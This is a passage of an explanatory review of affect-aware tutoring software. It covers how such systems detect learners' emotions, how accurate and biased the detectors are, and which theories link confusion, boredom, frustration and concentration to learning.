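# Steering learners' emotions: how affect-aware tutoring systems choose content and feedback, and the ethical objections

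## What an affect-aware tutoring system is

An affect-aware tutoring system is teaching software that estimates how a learner feels and adjusts its teaching to suit. Ordinary tutoring software tracks right and wrong answers and picks the next problem based on what the student seems to know. An affect-aware system also guesses whether the student is bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed, and that guess can change which problem comes next or what the tutor says. The idea came from affective computing, which Rosalind Picard of MIT defined as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotions. The field grew quickly after she published a book on it in 1997, and in the early 2000s her group worked on a "learning companion" for children. AutoTutor is a program that teaches subjects such as physics through typed conversation, and Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and their colleagues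 later made a version that responds to boredom, confusion and frustration.

In an invented example, a 13-year-old is adding fractions on a school laptop. She answers 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and 3/7 for 1/4 + 2/3, and the software marks both wrong. Then she types nothing for forty seconds. The program could wait, show a hint, switch to an easier problem, explain common denominators from the beginning, or display a message saying that lots of people find this hard. Her answers show that she added the numerators together and the denominators together both times, but they give little indication of why she stopped. A message will interrupt her if she is working out what went wrong, but waiting is probably the worst choice if she has given up. She may also just be talking to the person next to her.

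### The cycle

*Affect-Sensitive Instructional Strategies for Synchronous Distance Learning* (Morrison and Fedele, 2020), a review of the technology for the US Navy's submarine school, describes affect-sensitive teaching as a loop: assess the learner's state, understand what it means for instruction, choose an intervention, then assess again. The loop can be divided further into five steps.

1. Record behaviour. The log for the fractions student holds two answers, the time each one took, any requests for hints, and the pause. Some systems add a camera, a microphone or an eye tracker.
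2. Estimate the affective state. A statistical model called an affect detector turns the record into probabilities, say 0.5 that she is confused and 0.3 that she is frustrated. (Those numbers are invented, and real detectors make plenty of mistakes.)
3. Compare the estimate with a target state, meaning the state that the designers want her to be in. If they want steady concentration, her confusion is a problem. If they think a spell of confusion is useful, there may be nothing to fix yet.
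4. Choose an intervention, which covers anything the system does to change how she feels: a different task, a hint, a message, a new expression on an animated face. Leaving her alone is also an option.
5. Observe the result. Perhaps she starts typing again, and whatever she types goes into the record for the next round.

The comparison with a target is the easiest step to overlook, because many programs have no separate code for it. A rule like "if frustrated, encourage" has the target built in. This step also belongs to the part of the loop that researchers understood least as of 2020. James Lester, one of twelve specialists whom Morrison and Fedele interviewed, rated detection as the most mature part, choosing an intervention as fairly mature, and understanding what the learner's state means as the least mature.

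Interventions work at two scales. A tutor can choose the next problem to suit the learner, which Morrison and Fedele call task-loop adaptation, or change something within the current problem, which they call step-loop adaptation. Roughly, task-loop adaptation concerns content and step-loop adaptation concerns feedback. Designers can also act in advance by rewriting a passage that most students find maddening, which doesn't require the system to track students' feelings.

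*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths tutor that uses a simple version of the loop. One classifier reads the student's last message and another reads facial expressions from a webcam. The program reduces each reading to positive, neutral or negative. If only one reading is neutral, the program uses the other. If one is positive and the other negative, it uses the more confident one, so a 50% positive reading from the text and a 70% negative reading from the face come out as negative. Depending on the result, the program instructs the language model that writes the tutor's replies to challenge the student or to motivate her. In the paper's introduction the tutor challenges neutral students, but in its account of the design the tutor motivates them. This inconsistency is probably a slip, but the fractions student could easily be classed as neutral, since the webcam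 software reports "neutral" whenever it can't find a face.

Wei, Li and Jiang (2026), in *SLOW*, focus more on choosing the intervention. Their tutor drafts several replies, predicts how the learner would feel after each one, and uses the predictions to shape the reply it sends. Developers of earlier systems often logged their detectors' output for research but did not use it to shape the teaching, according to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026). Such a tutor has an affect detector but isn't affect-aware, because the detector's output never changes what the student sees.

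### What counts as an affective state

Researchers use the term "affective state" to avoid an argument about what counts as an emotion. Anger certainly does, but psychologists disagree about confusion, even though it comes with a recognisable feeling and a typical facial expression. D’Mello and Jensen use the broader term in *Emotional Learning Analytics* for this reason. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D’Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to feelings, defines an affective state as primarily a subjective feeling that influences thinking, and includes blends of feeling and thought such as confusion and boredom.

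On this account, emotions affect learning indirectly. Anxiety, for example, makes students worry about failure, which uses up working memory they need for fractions. A tutoring system can therefore try to reduce the worry, or it can change the task instead.

D'Mello and colleagues also separate emotions from moods and traits. An emotion is short, fairly intense and usually about something, such as a problem that annoys the student. A mood lasts longer, stays in the background and has no particular object, as when a student has felt flat since lunch. A trait is a stable tendency to feel a certain way. It lowers the threshold for the emotion, so a student prone to anxiety about maths becomes anxious more easily. All of these could produce the same forty seconds of silence, but an easier problem will do little for a low mood that began at lunch. D'Mello and colleagues assume that a tutoring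 system cannot manage traits and long-lasting moods, and they deal mostly with emotions and the blends.

Four states come up often in this field. Confusion signals a problem with knowledge, where something doesn't fit and the learner can't yet see why. Frustration signals an obstacle she can't easily get past. Boredom signals a problem with stimulation, and it can set in because the work is too easy, too hard or apparently pointless. Engaged concentration is absorbed attention to the task. Many researchers treat it as the same thing as "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's word for complete absorption in an activity. None of the four is on the usual lists of basic emotions, which include fear, anger, sadness and joy. In *An Affective Model of Interplay Between Emotions and Learning*, which set out the plan for the MIT learning companion, Kort, Reilly and Picard complained that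 existing theories left out the feelings commonly seen in science and maths lessons.

Another way to describe feelings is to place them on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sleepy to active). D'Mello and colleagues argue that labels serve a tutor better, because boredom and frustration are both unpleasant but a bored student and a frustrated one need quite different handling. Their conclusion seems right, but confusion and frustration would be a better example. The arousal scale should already separate boredom from frustration, at least in theory, since boredom is sluggish and frustration is agitated. Confusion and frustration are harder to separate because both are unpleasant and active, yet a tutor might well want to leave a confused student to think and step in quickly for a frustrated one.

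Average ratings on the scales can also hide important emotions. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang (2025) had three language models annotate students' conversations with an AI tutor, using both number scales and free-text labels. The average ratings were mildly positive, with moderate arousal, but the labels showed that confusion and curiosity were common and that frustration, though rarer, sometimes derailed the work.

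MathBuddy drops even the arousal scale and classifies emotions only as positive, neutral or negative, so bored and frustrated students both get a tutor instructed to motivate them. More specific labels such as "bored" can also hide differences that matter. D'Mello and colleagues describe an experiment by Durik and Harackiewicz (2007) in which telling students with low competence how relevant maths was to their lives made them value it less, because they found the message threatening. Such a message could help a student who is bored because they see no point in the work, but not one who is bored because they can't do it.

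### Five points at which a tutor can act

Once a system has an estimate of the student's emotional state and a target state, it needs a way to move the student from one to the other. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, sorts the ways people manage their own feelings into five groups by when they take effect. The first four act before an emotion has fully developed, and the fifth acts afterwards. D'Mello and colleagues apply this scheme to tutoring systems, though they call the fit loose.

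| Point | Gross's exam example | A system reviewed by D’Mello and colleagues | The fractions student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the situation | Have dinner with a funny friend and skip the study session with nervous classmates | Operation ARA, a game about research methods, puts the learner in a discussion where two animated characters contradict each other, so as to cause confusion | Switch her to a different kind of problem |
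| Modify the situation | Tell the friend that you'd rather not talk about the exam | UNC-ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, adds an explanation when a student answers correctly but sounds unsure | Keep the sum but break it into smaller steps |
| Direct attention | Count ceiling tiles when the conversation turns upsetting | GazeTutor follows the student's eyes and tells her to look back at the tutor or the picture | Highlight the two denominators |
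| Change the meaning | Remind yourself that it's only a test | AutoTutor puts the difficulty down to the material: "Some of this material can be confusing" | Tell her that adding the bottoms is a very common mistake |
| Alter the response | Hide your embarrassment after failing | AutoTutor's animated face and voice express sympathy | Have an animated tutor look calm and friendly |

The last row fits least well. Gross describes people changing their own reaction, for instance by keeping a straight face. Software can't do this for a student, so D'Mello and colleagues use the row for the tutor's own displays of emotion, reasoning that people catch emotions from one another.

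Operation ARA sets out to make people feel confused, which still counts as regulating emotion. Gross notes that people sometimes increase unpleasant emotions or reduce pleasant ones. He holds that regulation is neither good nor bad in itself, since the techniques that let medical staff get through an operation may also help a torturer feel nothing.

Gross's account is mostly about how people regulate their own emotions. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, widen the definition to attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". They describe a sequence that looks a lot like the tutor's cycle, in which someone identifies a need, selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it worked. With a tutor, someone other than the student has decided that the student's emotion needs changing.

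### Three aims that are easy to mix up

Designers have different reasons for wanting to know how a student feels, and it is easy to run them together.

One aim of these systems is to teach better by using emotion as evidence of what a student knows. Spaulding, Gordon and Breazeal, in *Affect-Aware Student Models for Robot Tutors*, used video of 38 children aged four to eight playing a story game, 25 of them with a small robot. The game occasionally asked the child to find a particular word on the screen. A standard method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, uses right and wrong answers to update the probability that a child has mastered a skill. Spaulding and colleagues added two more observations: whether the child was smiling and whether the child looked engaged. The model learns how likely a smile is from children who have the skill and from children who don't, then uses the presence or absence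 of a smile to update its estimate. It predicted new data better than the version that used answers alone. The method uses smiles only as evidence of reading skill, so it doesn't depend on anyone caring whether the children are happy.

Another aim is to relieve distress. Klein, Moon and Picard, in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, built a program to help people recover from bad feelings they have while using computers. Slides by Picard (2005) describe the method: recognise that the situation is frustrating, ask whether the person is willing to talk, listen, sympathise, and apologise on the computer's behalf. In a test with 70 people, those who got this treatment behaved with less frustration afterwards than those the computer ignored or only allowed to vent. By that standard, a tutor succeeds if the fractions student feels better, even if she learns nothing about fractions.

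A tutor steers a learner's emotions when it chooses an intervention to produce a particular feeling, because its designers expect that feeling to help the learner learn. The feeling needn't be pleasant. Kort and colleagues wrote that they wanted to help students keep moving through the whole learning process, including setbacks, rather than keep them in its happy, curious part. They regarded the feelings that come with failure as useful signals about how to learn better.

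Psychologists similarly distinguish hedonic reasons for managing emotion (to feel better) from instrumental ones (to get something done). Pauw, Kirin and Righetti (2026), in *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?*, studied how romantic partners help each other after setbacks. People judged the same kinds of help differently depending on whether they wanted comfort or progress, though help with solving the problem looked promising for both. Tutoring software is very different from a romantic partner, but its help with a problem can probably serve both aims too. For example, a good explanation of common denominators might well cheer a student up and teach her something.

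The aims lead to different responses if she is confused but still thinking. A tutor built to relieve distress would offer an easier sum. One built to steer might leave her confused for another minute, if its designers believe she can resolve the confusion herself. One that uses emotion purely as evidence would treat the confusion as a sign of what she doesn't understand about denominators. Any of them might show her the same friendly message, so a reader often can't tell from a transcript which aim the designers had in mind.

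## How the system estimates what a learner feels

The tutor works from an estimate of what the student feels, and no instrument can check that estimate against the feeling itself. The estimate comes from an affect detector, which learns from examples. Researchers collect moments for which somebody has already named the student's affective state, describe each moment in numbers, and run a program that finds patterns linking the numbers to the names. The detector can then score new, unlabelled moments.

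### Building a detector

The labels come either from the students or from people watching them. For self-reports, the software stops now and then to ask students how they feel. For observation, many researchers use the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP). A BROMP observer looks at one student at a time, in a set order, and takes up to 20 seconds to identify and record the first affective state she sees. She can use anything she can observe, including the student's face, posture, talk with classmates and actions on the screen. To qualify, a trainee must reach a kappa above 0.6 with the trainer. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance (0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect agreement), so a qualified observer may still differ from her trainer fairly often.

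The numbers that describe each moment are called features. For the fractions student, the log might yield two errors in the last two answers, no hint requests in the last minute, and 40 seconds since her last action. A detector that uses only features from the log is called sensor-free. Other detectors use a camera, with software that estimates whether the learner's brows have risen or lips have tightened. Others use a microphone to measure pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Shen and colleagues put sensors on learners' bodies to guide a content recommender.

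Cameras and microphones raise questions about privacy and biometric-data law, and they can also fail in ordinary classroom use. D'Mello and Jensen describe face detectors for a physics game that 137 students played in class. The detectors worked in only 65% of cases, because students moved, covered their faces or sat in poor light. Log-based detectors for the same game were less accurate but nearly always available, and combining the two covered 98% of cases with little loss of accuracy.

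A program called a classifier links features to labels. Researchers usually train a separate classifier for each state, so one estimates whether the learner is bored and another whether the learner is confused. One common type, logistic regression, gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Long pauses might raise the probability of confusion, and quick correct answers might lower it.

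Researchers then need to test the detector on students whose data was not used to train it. If the same student appears in both sets, the classifier can learn her habits and repeat her usual label, which can be mistaken for an ability to detect emotion. The usual safeguard is to divide the students into groups, for example four, then train on three and test on the fourth, repeating until each group has been the test group. Some studies skip this step. In *Decoding Student Minds*, Ben Chaabene, Hammami and Kahloul (2025) built a conversational tutor that estimates stress and engagement from text and voice, and tried it with 45 programming students who averaged 16 sessions each. They acknowledge that they had no test group of unseen students and that information could have leaked from training into testing. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work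 with a new class.

### How accurate detectors are

Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a frustration detector, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen moment when a student was frustrated gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment when a student wasn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. A detector with an AUC of 0.73 ranks about 73 in every 100 such pairs correctly.

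Zambrano, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *From Reaction to Anticipation*, studied 312 middle-school students using ASSISTments, an online maths platform. After some problems, students answered a prompt by choosing engaged concentration, confusion, frustration, boredom or "none", which produced 544 reports. The researchers computed 58 features, such as recent errors, hints and the time since the last action, and trained and tested detectors on the 265 reports with enough earlier activity to support predictions three minutes ahead. The best AUC was 0.727 for frustration, 0.671 for confusion, 0.638 for boredom and 0.503 for engaged concentration, where 0.5 is chance.

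Engaged concentration is the state designers most often want students to be in, but it was the one the detectors couldn't identify. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the concentration detector flagged 37% of the moments when students said they were concentrating and 50% of the moments when they said they were bored. A tutor that used it to decide when to leave students alone would be more likely to leave a bored student alone than a concentrating one.

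Zambrano and colleagues also tried to predict feelings in advance. To predict 60 seconds ahead, they gave the classifier only the actions from at least 60 seconds before the report. Predictions stayed above chance up to 120 seconds ahead for confusion, 50 for boredom and 40 for frustration. "Above chance" meant an average AUC at least one standard deviation above 0.5, a fairly lenient bar. Some of these forecasts may have detected feelings that had already begun. Earlier research on ASSISTments found that frustration can last two minutes and boredom five, so a student who reports boredom was quite possibly already bored 50 seconds earlier. Confusion lasts a minute at most on those estimates, so a two-minute forecast probably does predict some confusion before it starts. Both early detection and true prediction would help a tutor step in sooner.

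*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results for MATHia, another maths program for schools. The researchers used BROMP labels and 157 features from the logs.

| State | AUC in ASSISTments, with students' own labels (Zambrano and colleagues) | AUC in MATHia, with observers' labels (Nasiar and colleagues) |
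|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 0.727 | 0.74 |
| Confusion | 0.671 | 0.65 |
| Boredom | 0.638 | 0.68 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.503 | 0.66 |

The two sets of scores are close except for engaged concentration. The source of the labels is the most obvious explanation for that gap, but it may not account for all of it because the platforms and students also differ. Progress over time looks slow. D'Mello and Jensen describe ASSISTments detectors from 2014, also using observers' labels, that scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on a measure similar to AUC.

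Detectors can also fail outright. In *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment*, Harrison, Wixon and colleagues built models from the logs of 85 eighth-graders who used the tutor MathSpring in 2016 and 2017. Their two frustration models had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. Of eight models covering four feelings, only one, for interest, did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer.

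One of Harrison and colleagues' strongest predictors was the number of times MathSpring flashed its hint button or showed a message from its animated companion. More of these prompts were associated with more frustration and less interest, probably because the software intervenes after wrong answers, which are frustrating. The tutor's own behaviour is therefore one of the detector's inputs, so a designer who changes when the tutor intervenes may also need to retrain the detector.

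### Students and observers disagree

In several studies, trained observers recorded engaged concentration more than 60% of the time. The ASSISTments students chose it in about 28% of their reports, and chose "none" slightly more often. Perhaps many students don't notice that they are absorbed, or observers count anyone quietly facing the screen as concentrating.

The gap also appears when both methods cover the same students, so differences between groups can't explain it. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label from 124 middle-school students playing *Crystal Island*, a science mystery game. Observers recorded engaged concentration over 80% of the time and boredom about 5%. The students reported being focused 29% of the time and bored 32%. Timing may account for some of the difference, since students mostly reported their feelings at milestones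 in the story, while the observers sampled the whole lesson.

The researchers then trained one set of detectors on the students' labels and another on the observers' labels, and ran both on the same 20-second clips. The outputs were only weakly correlated, at 0.09 for the two boredom detectors and 0.24 for the best pair, which detected happiness or delight. The student-trained boredom detector correlated more strongly with the observer-trained confusion detector (0.17) than with the observer-trained boredom detector.

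Students' self-reports and observers' labels both have known faults. Students may answer carelessly or try to look good, and the question itself may change how they feel. Observers can't see a feeling that a student hides. The two methods may also measure different things, since a student can work dutifully through material that bores her. In *Crystal Island*, higher scores on the boredom detector trained on students' reports went with lower confidence in the subject (a correlation of -0.29), while higher scores on the one trained on observers' labels went with smaller learning gains (-0.39). A designer who cares mainly about test scores therefore has some reason to prefer observers' labels, but the tutor would then respond to some students as bored who would say they aren't.

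### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's AUC doesn't depend on how common a state is, but the usefulness of its alerts does. Suppose students are frustrated in 8.3% of 1,000 moments, roughly the share in the ASSISTments reports, and a detector catches 60% of the frustrated moments and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. The 60% and 25% are invented for illustration, though a detector with an AUC of about 0.7 could easily produce them.

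- There are 83 frustrated moments. The detector flags about 50 and misses 33.
- There are 917 other moments. The detector flags about 229 of them.
- That makes 279 alarms, of which 50 are right, or 18%.

If the tutor checked a student every 20 seconds through a 40-minute lesson, it would raise about 33 alarms, and only about 6 would be right.

A stricter cut-off makes each alarm more likely to be right but misses more students. At the cut-off Zambrano and colleagues used, their frustration detector raised about 18 alarms on the 265 moments, and about 7 were right. It missed nearly four-fifths of the frustration. Their confusion detector raised about 34 alarms, of which 10 were right and another 8 were cases of frustration. It seems to be better at detecting that a student is in difficulty than at identifying the kind of difficulty, which is a problem if confusion and frustration call for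 different responses.

Designers therefore need to judge an intervention by its effect on students who don't need it. An optional hint does little harm to a student who is coping, but a switch to an easier problem takes away work she could have done. In the example, a message telling her that she seems frustrated would be wrong about four times in five. The tutor could ask her how she feels before acting, but this would add another interruption. False alarms also complicate research, since a trial of that message would mostly measure its effect on students who weren't frustrated.

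Errors in estimating a student's emotion at a single moment matter less when researchers average many estimates. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study that ran the ASSISTments detectors over old logs from 3,707 students and found that the estimated states predicted who enrolled in college years later. This suggests that the detectors capture something lasting about students, though it may not be emotion. The detectors' inputs include students' mistakes and hint requests, which probably predict college enrolment on their own.

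### Reading emotion from faces

Software that reads emotions from a webcam relies on the assumption that particular facial movements reveal particular feelings. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face and often make the face for some other reason. The second problem is more serious for a tutoring system, because it has to infer the feeling from the face. Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements aren't reliable or specific enough, across people, situations and cultures, to diagnose an emotion.

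*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People showed the expected facial expression in about 22% of episodes of an emotion, and the correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31.

Defenders of the older view, known as basic emotion theory, accept that expressions vary but attribute the variation to cultural rules about which feelings to show, people's control over their reactions, differences in facial muscles, and researchers' measurement errors. They hold that each emotion still has a characteristic expression, which these influences distort or hide. If they are right, more precise measurement should help software recognize emotions, whereas if emotions have no fixed expressions, software will need to know much more about the situation, however good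 its camera is. On either view, a tutoring system may struggle to detect the frustration of a student who hides it from her classmates.

This dispute is about six other emotions, so it doesn't settle whether a camera can detect boredom, confusion or frustration. The face and body detectors for the physics game had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.87 against BROMP labels. But BROMP observers also look at faces, so the scores partly measure how well the software reproduces an observer's judgment, which may be wrong.

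In *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, Wang, Yang and Chen (2025) tested two general-purpose models that accept both images and text. The models sorted 5,000 images of students watching teaching videos into confused, distracted, happy, tired and neutral. They got 51% and 55% right, where random guessing would get 20%. Both were good at spotting happiness, but neither found more than 2% of the distracted students. For confusion, one scored 0.65 and the other 0.27 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Both were small models, released in September 2024 and January 2025, so current ones may well do better. All 82 students in the image collection were Asian, so the study doesn't show how well the models would do with anyone else.

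### Accuracy for different groups

A detector's average score can hide how badly it works for some students. In the MATHia study, Nasiar and colleagues asked students to complete the sentence "I am…" twenty times and grouped them by what they wrote. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for students who described themselves as boys and 0.62 for those who described themselves as girls. For students who named a particular West African nationality, it was 0.55, close to chance. The boredom detector's lowest AUC was 0.56, for students who called themselves good at maths or good students.

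These groups were small, with 13 boys, 21 girls and 18 West African students in the survey, and Nasiar and colleagues present the gaps as reasons to test larger samples, not as proof of bias. The gaps can also depend on the measure used. The frustration detector ranked moments better for boys, but it scored better for girls on a second measure that accounts for how common frustration is. Nasiar and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which detectors failed to carry over between urban and other schools, and a 2024 study in which facial detectors made more errors on students with darker skin.

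Other results are more encouraging. D'Mello and Jensen report that the physics-game detectors generalised across genders and ethnicities. They also describe log-based models for Algebra Nation, a maths platform, trained on 133,966 self-reports from 69,174 students. Models trained on one group of students did about as well on the others, but they were only modestly accurate for any group, with an average correlation of 0.25 between predicted and reported feelings. A detector may or may not transfer to a new school, and a designer can only find out by collecting some labels there.

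### Language models as raters

Designers of a tutor built on a large language model can ask a model what the student seems to feel instead of training a classifier for the task. Zhang did this for 261 undergraduates learning to program, and combined three models' labels to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. In the combined labels, 46% of student turns were neutral, 22% confused and 9% frustrated, but Zhang had no human labels to check these labels against.

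Agreement between models is a poor substitute for that comparison. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models 100 excerpts from maths lessons with human tutors and asked why the student had gone wrong. The possible answers included uncertainty, a slip in the working and a gap in understanding, so the study tested diagnosis more than emotion recognition. The models agreed strongly with one another (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) but less well with the labels that two human raters had settled on (0.52 to 0.60). Neither a majority vote of the three nor a more capable model at maximum reasoning effort did better than the best of the three.

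All three models diagnosed a gap in understanding too often and too rarely labelled an excerpt as containing too little evidence. They used that label for 9–10% of the excerpts, while the humans used it for 21%. In one case the recording cut out while a student was partway through a division, and all three models labelled her as not understanding the concept. The task was hard for people too. Before the two human raters discussed their differences, their agreement with each other was only 0.59, about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels.

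Language models may also have trouble identifying emotions from text. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) took 33,679 accounts of personal experiences in which people had named their own feelings, hid the emotion words, and asked 14 language models to fill them in. The models' answers often didn't match what people had written. The accounts didn't come from tutoring sessions, but they have the advantage that each label came from the person who had the feeling.

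Researchers can reduce the guesswork by tying the label to something visible in the text. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, had a language model label confusion in 16,851 exchanges between students and an AI tutor. They counted students as confused if they repeated a question, rephrased the same difficulty or made the same error again. A definition like this may be enough for a tutor to decide whether to explain something again. But a student who repeats a question may be annoyed rather than confused, and the rules never count the first message of a conversation as confused, even if it reads "I don't get any of this". The method also depends on written messages, so it could not label the fractions student during the forty seconds when they typed nothing.

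## Why some emotional states are treated as better for learning

A detector can estimate that the fractions student is confused, but someone still has to decide whether she should be. Designers decide this when they pick a target state, and they usually defend the choice by saying that students in that state learn more. (Whether learning is the right standard is a separate question.)

### The design assumption

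According to Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *How does Students’ Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?*, the hypothesis on which this research rests is that software which detects and responds to students' feelings will be more engaging and will teach better. For a tutor that steers, the hypothesis comes down to three claims:

1. Students learn more in the target state than they would in the state they are in now.
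2. The system can move students into the target state.
3. Students learn more when the system moves them there.

If students who concentrate get higher test scores, concentrating may have helped them, but they may also have found it easy to concentrate because they already understood the lesson, or they may like maths and practise at home. In those last two cases, making other students concentrate might not raise their scores. To test whether an emotional state improves learning, a researcher would have to change a student's feelings and keep everything else the same. That is very hard, because most ways of changing how a student feels about fractions also change how she works on them.

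The claim that the system can produce the state is easier to test, because researchers can randomly assign half the students to receive an intervention and compare how the two groups feel afterwards.

The last claim can fail even if the other two are true. A tutor could get the student absorbed by replacing fractions with sums she can already do, but she would be concentrating on the wrong material. Researchers need a randomised trial that ends with a test of learning, but even a good result wouldn't prove that the change in feeling caused it. A clear explanation of common denominators could improve both her mood and her score without the mood affecting the score.

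### Four theories of feeling and learning

Designers have mostly taken their target states from four theories. The best known is Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, in which people become absorbed in a task when its challenge matches their skill. They get bored if the task seems too easy and anxious if it seems too hard. San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction*, note that education researchers often substitute frustration for anxiety, which observers rarely see in classes using tutoring software. Flow theory implies that a tutoring program should keep adjusting the difficulty to suit the student, which is convenient because these programs already estimate what each student knows.

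According to the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun's control-value theory, a student's feelings depend on how much control she thinks she has over an activity and its outcome, and on how much she values it. As D'Mello and colleagues explain, the theory traces boredom to too little value, or to too little or too much control, so a problem of the right difficulty can still bore her if she doesn't value it. The designer therefore needs to find out what is causing the boredom before choosing a remedy.

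Kort, Reilly and Picard's spiral model of learning has no single best emotional state. One axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant feelings, and the other from building knowledge to "un-learning", which means discarding wrong ideas. A student begins curious, becomes puzzled when something doesn't fit, gets frustrated while giving up a wrong idea, feels hopeful as she tries a new one, and then becomes curious again. The tutor's task is to keep her moving through this cycle, which is drawn as a spiral because she knows more after each circuit. In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, Baker, D’Mello and colleagues (2010) point out that the model was presented without supporting data.

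The fourth theory is the one that gives confusion its good name. In the model that D’Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, set out, an engaged student meets something that conflicts with what she believes. The fractions student's answer to 1/2 + 1/3 was 2/5, which is smaller than the 1/2 she started with. If she notices this, she should be confused, and what happens next depends on how she handles it:

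- If she ignores the conflict, the confusion passes quickly and she learns little from it.
- If she works on it and finds the mistake, she goes back to being engaged, with a better idea of how fractions work.
- If she works on it and keeps failing, she risks becoming frustrated. If the frustration lasts, she may get bored and give up.

D'Mello and Graesser suggest that there is a "zone of optimal confusion". The conflict that causes the confusion has to be large enough for the learner to notice but not so large that it bewilders her, and the confusion has to last long enough for her to start working on it but not so long that it frustrates her. They use two thresholds for size and two for duration, but give no values and expect them to depend on the student, the material and the task.

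| Theory | Why the fractions student may have stopped | What a tutor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | The sums are too hard for her | Give her easier ones |
| Control-value | She thinks she can't do them, or sees no reason to | Find out which, then make success seem possible or explain the point |
| Learning spiral | She has given up her old method and has no new one yet | Help her on to the next stage, even if it isn't a pleasant one |
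| D'Mello and Graesser's model | She has noticed that 2/5 is less than 1/2 | Let her work on it, and step in before she gives up |

The theories can conflict over how to treat the same student. A tutor that followed flow theory strictly would remove much of the difficulty that D'Mello and Graesser want the student to face. A newer model from Ocumpaugh and colleagues, SDVET (skills, difficulty, value, efficacy and time), is meant to explain when difficulty is bearable. According to the summary by Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) in *Emotions in Action*, a student who values a hard task and believes she can manage it may feel a "pleasant" frustration, much as people do with a difficult video game. Another student may find the same difficulty intolerable, and even the confident one will eventually run out of patience. This sounds right, but a tutor using the model has to estimate five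 things instead of flow theory's two.

### What the correlations show

Much of the interest in confusion goes back to a small study by Craig and colleagues (2004). As 34 people used AutoTutor, observers watched them for 30 seconds every five minutes and recorded their feelings. D'Mello and Graesser report that when the researchers analysed the states together, only confusion predicted how much people learned. Boredom went with poorer learning in a simple correlation, but Karumbaiah and colleagues note that this link disappeared in the study's other analyses. The observers recorded only one "eureka" moment in 20 hours of sessions, but they could easily have missed most of them between observations.

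Karumbaiah and colleagues followed the citations to that study, and the citations to those papers, and so on. They found 39 studies that compared specific feelings with a result outside the software, such as a test, a course grade or college enrolment. Their counts for the four main states can be grouped like this:

| State | Studies | Positive, or positive and null | Null only | Negative, or negative and null | Both positive and negative |
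|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 26 | 19 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion | 20 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Boredom | 22 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

No study of engaged concentration found a negative relationship with learning. Boredom had negative results most often, with 12 of its 22 studies finding at least one, compared with 8 of 20 for confusion and 6 of 20 for frustration. But nine of the boredom studies found no statistically significant relationship, and five found at least one positive relationship. Researchers usually explained the positive results by saying that easy work had bored strong students. Karumbaiah and colleagues found no evidence yet for that explanation.

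A count like this gives a study of 30 students the same weight as one of thousands, and a null result from 30 students may only mean that the sample was too small. This matters most for frustration, which is rare. Studies that labelled feelings with automated detectors found significant relationships more often than those that asked students to recall their feelings afterwards. Karumbaiah and colleagues suggest that larger samples may explain the difference. The detectors may also be partly measuring students' mistakes, as in the study of college enrolment.

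The results for confusion depend heavily on where the research took place. Of the eight studies with a negative result, seven were in classrooms. The laboratory studies used only undergraduates and graduate students, often for 30 to 45 minutes, with a quick test at the end. The classroom studies mostly ran for days, months or years, and some measured grades or college enrolment. Perhaps older students are better at getting themselves out of confusion, or perhaps half an hour is too short for confusion to do much harm. Either way, the evidence for letting 13-year-olds stay confused comes mostly from older students.

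#### Boredom lasts

Baker and colleagues asked which feelings persist, since a tutor has little reason to respond to a feeling that will pass by itself. In the United States, they had 28 undergraduates use AutoTutor for 32 minutes and then judge their own feelings from video at 20-second intervals. In the Philippines, observers watched 36 high-school students play *The Incredible Machine*, a puzzle game, for ten minutes, and 140 students use the algebra tutor Aplusix for 45 minutes.

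To measure persistence they used a statistic called L, which corrects for how common a state is:

L = (P(next | now) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next))

P(next) is how often the next state occurs overall, and P(next | now) is how often it occurs right after the student's current state. When L measures persistence, the two states are the same. An L of 0 means that a student who is bored now is as likely to be bored at the next observation as at any other, and an L of 1 means that boredom always continues.

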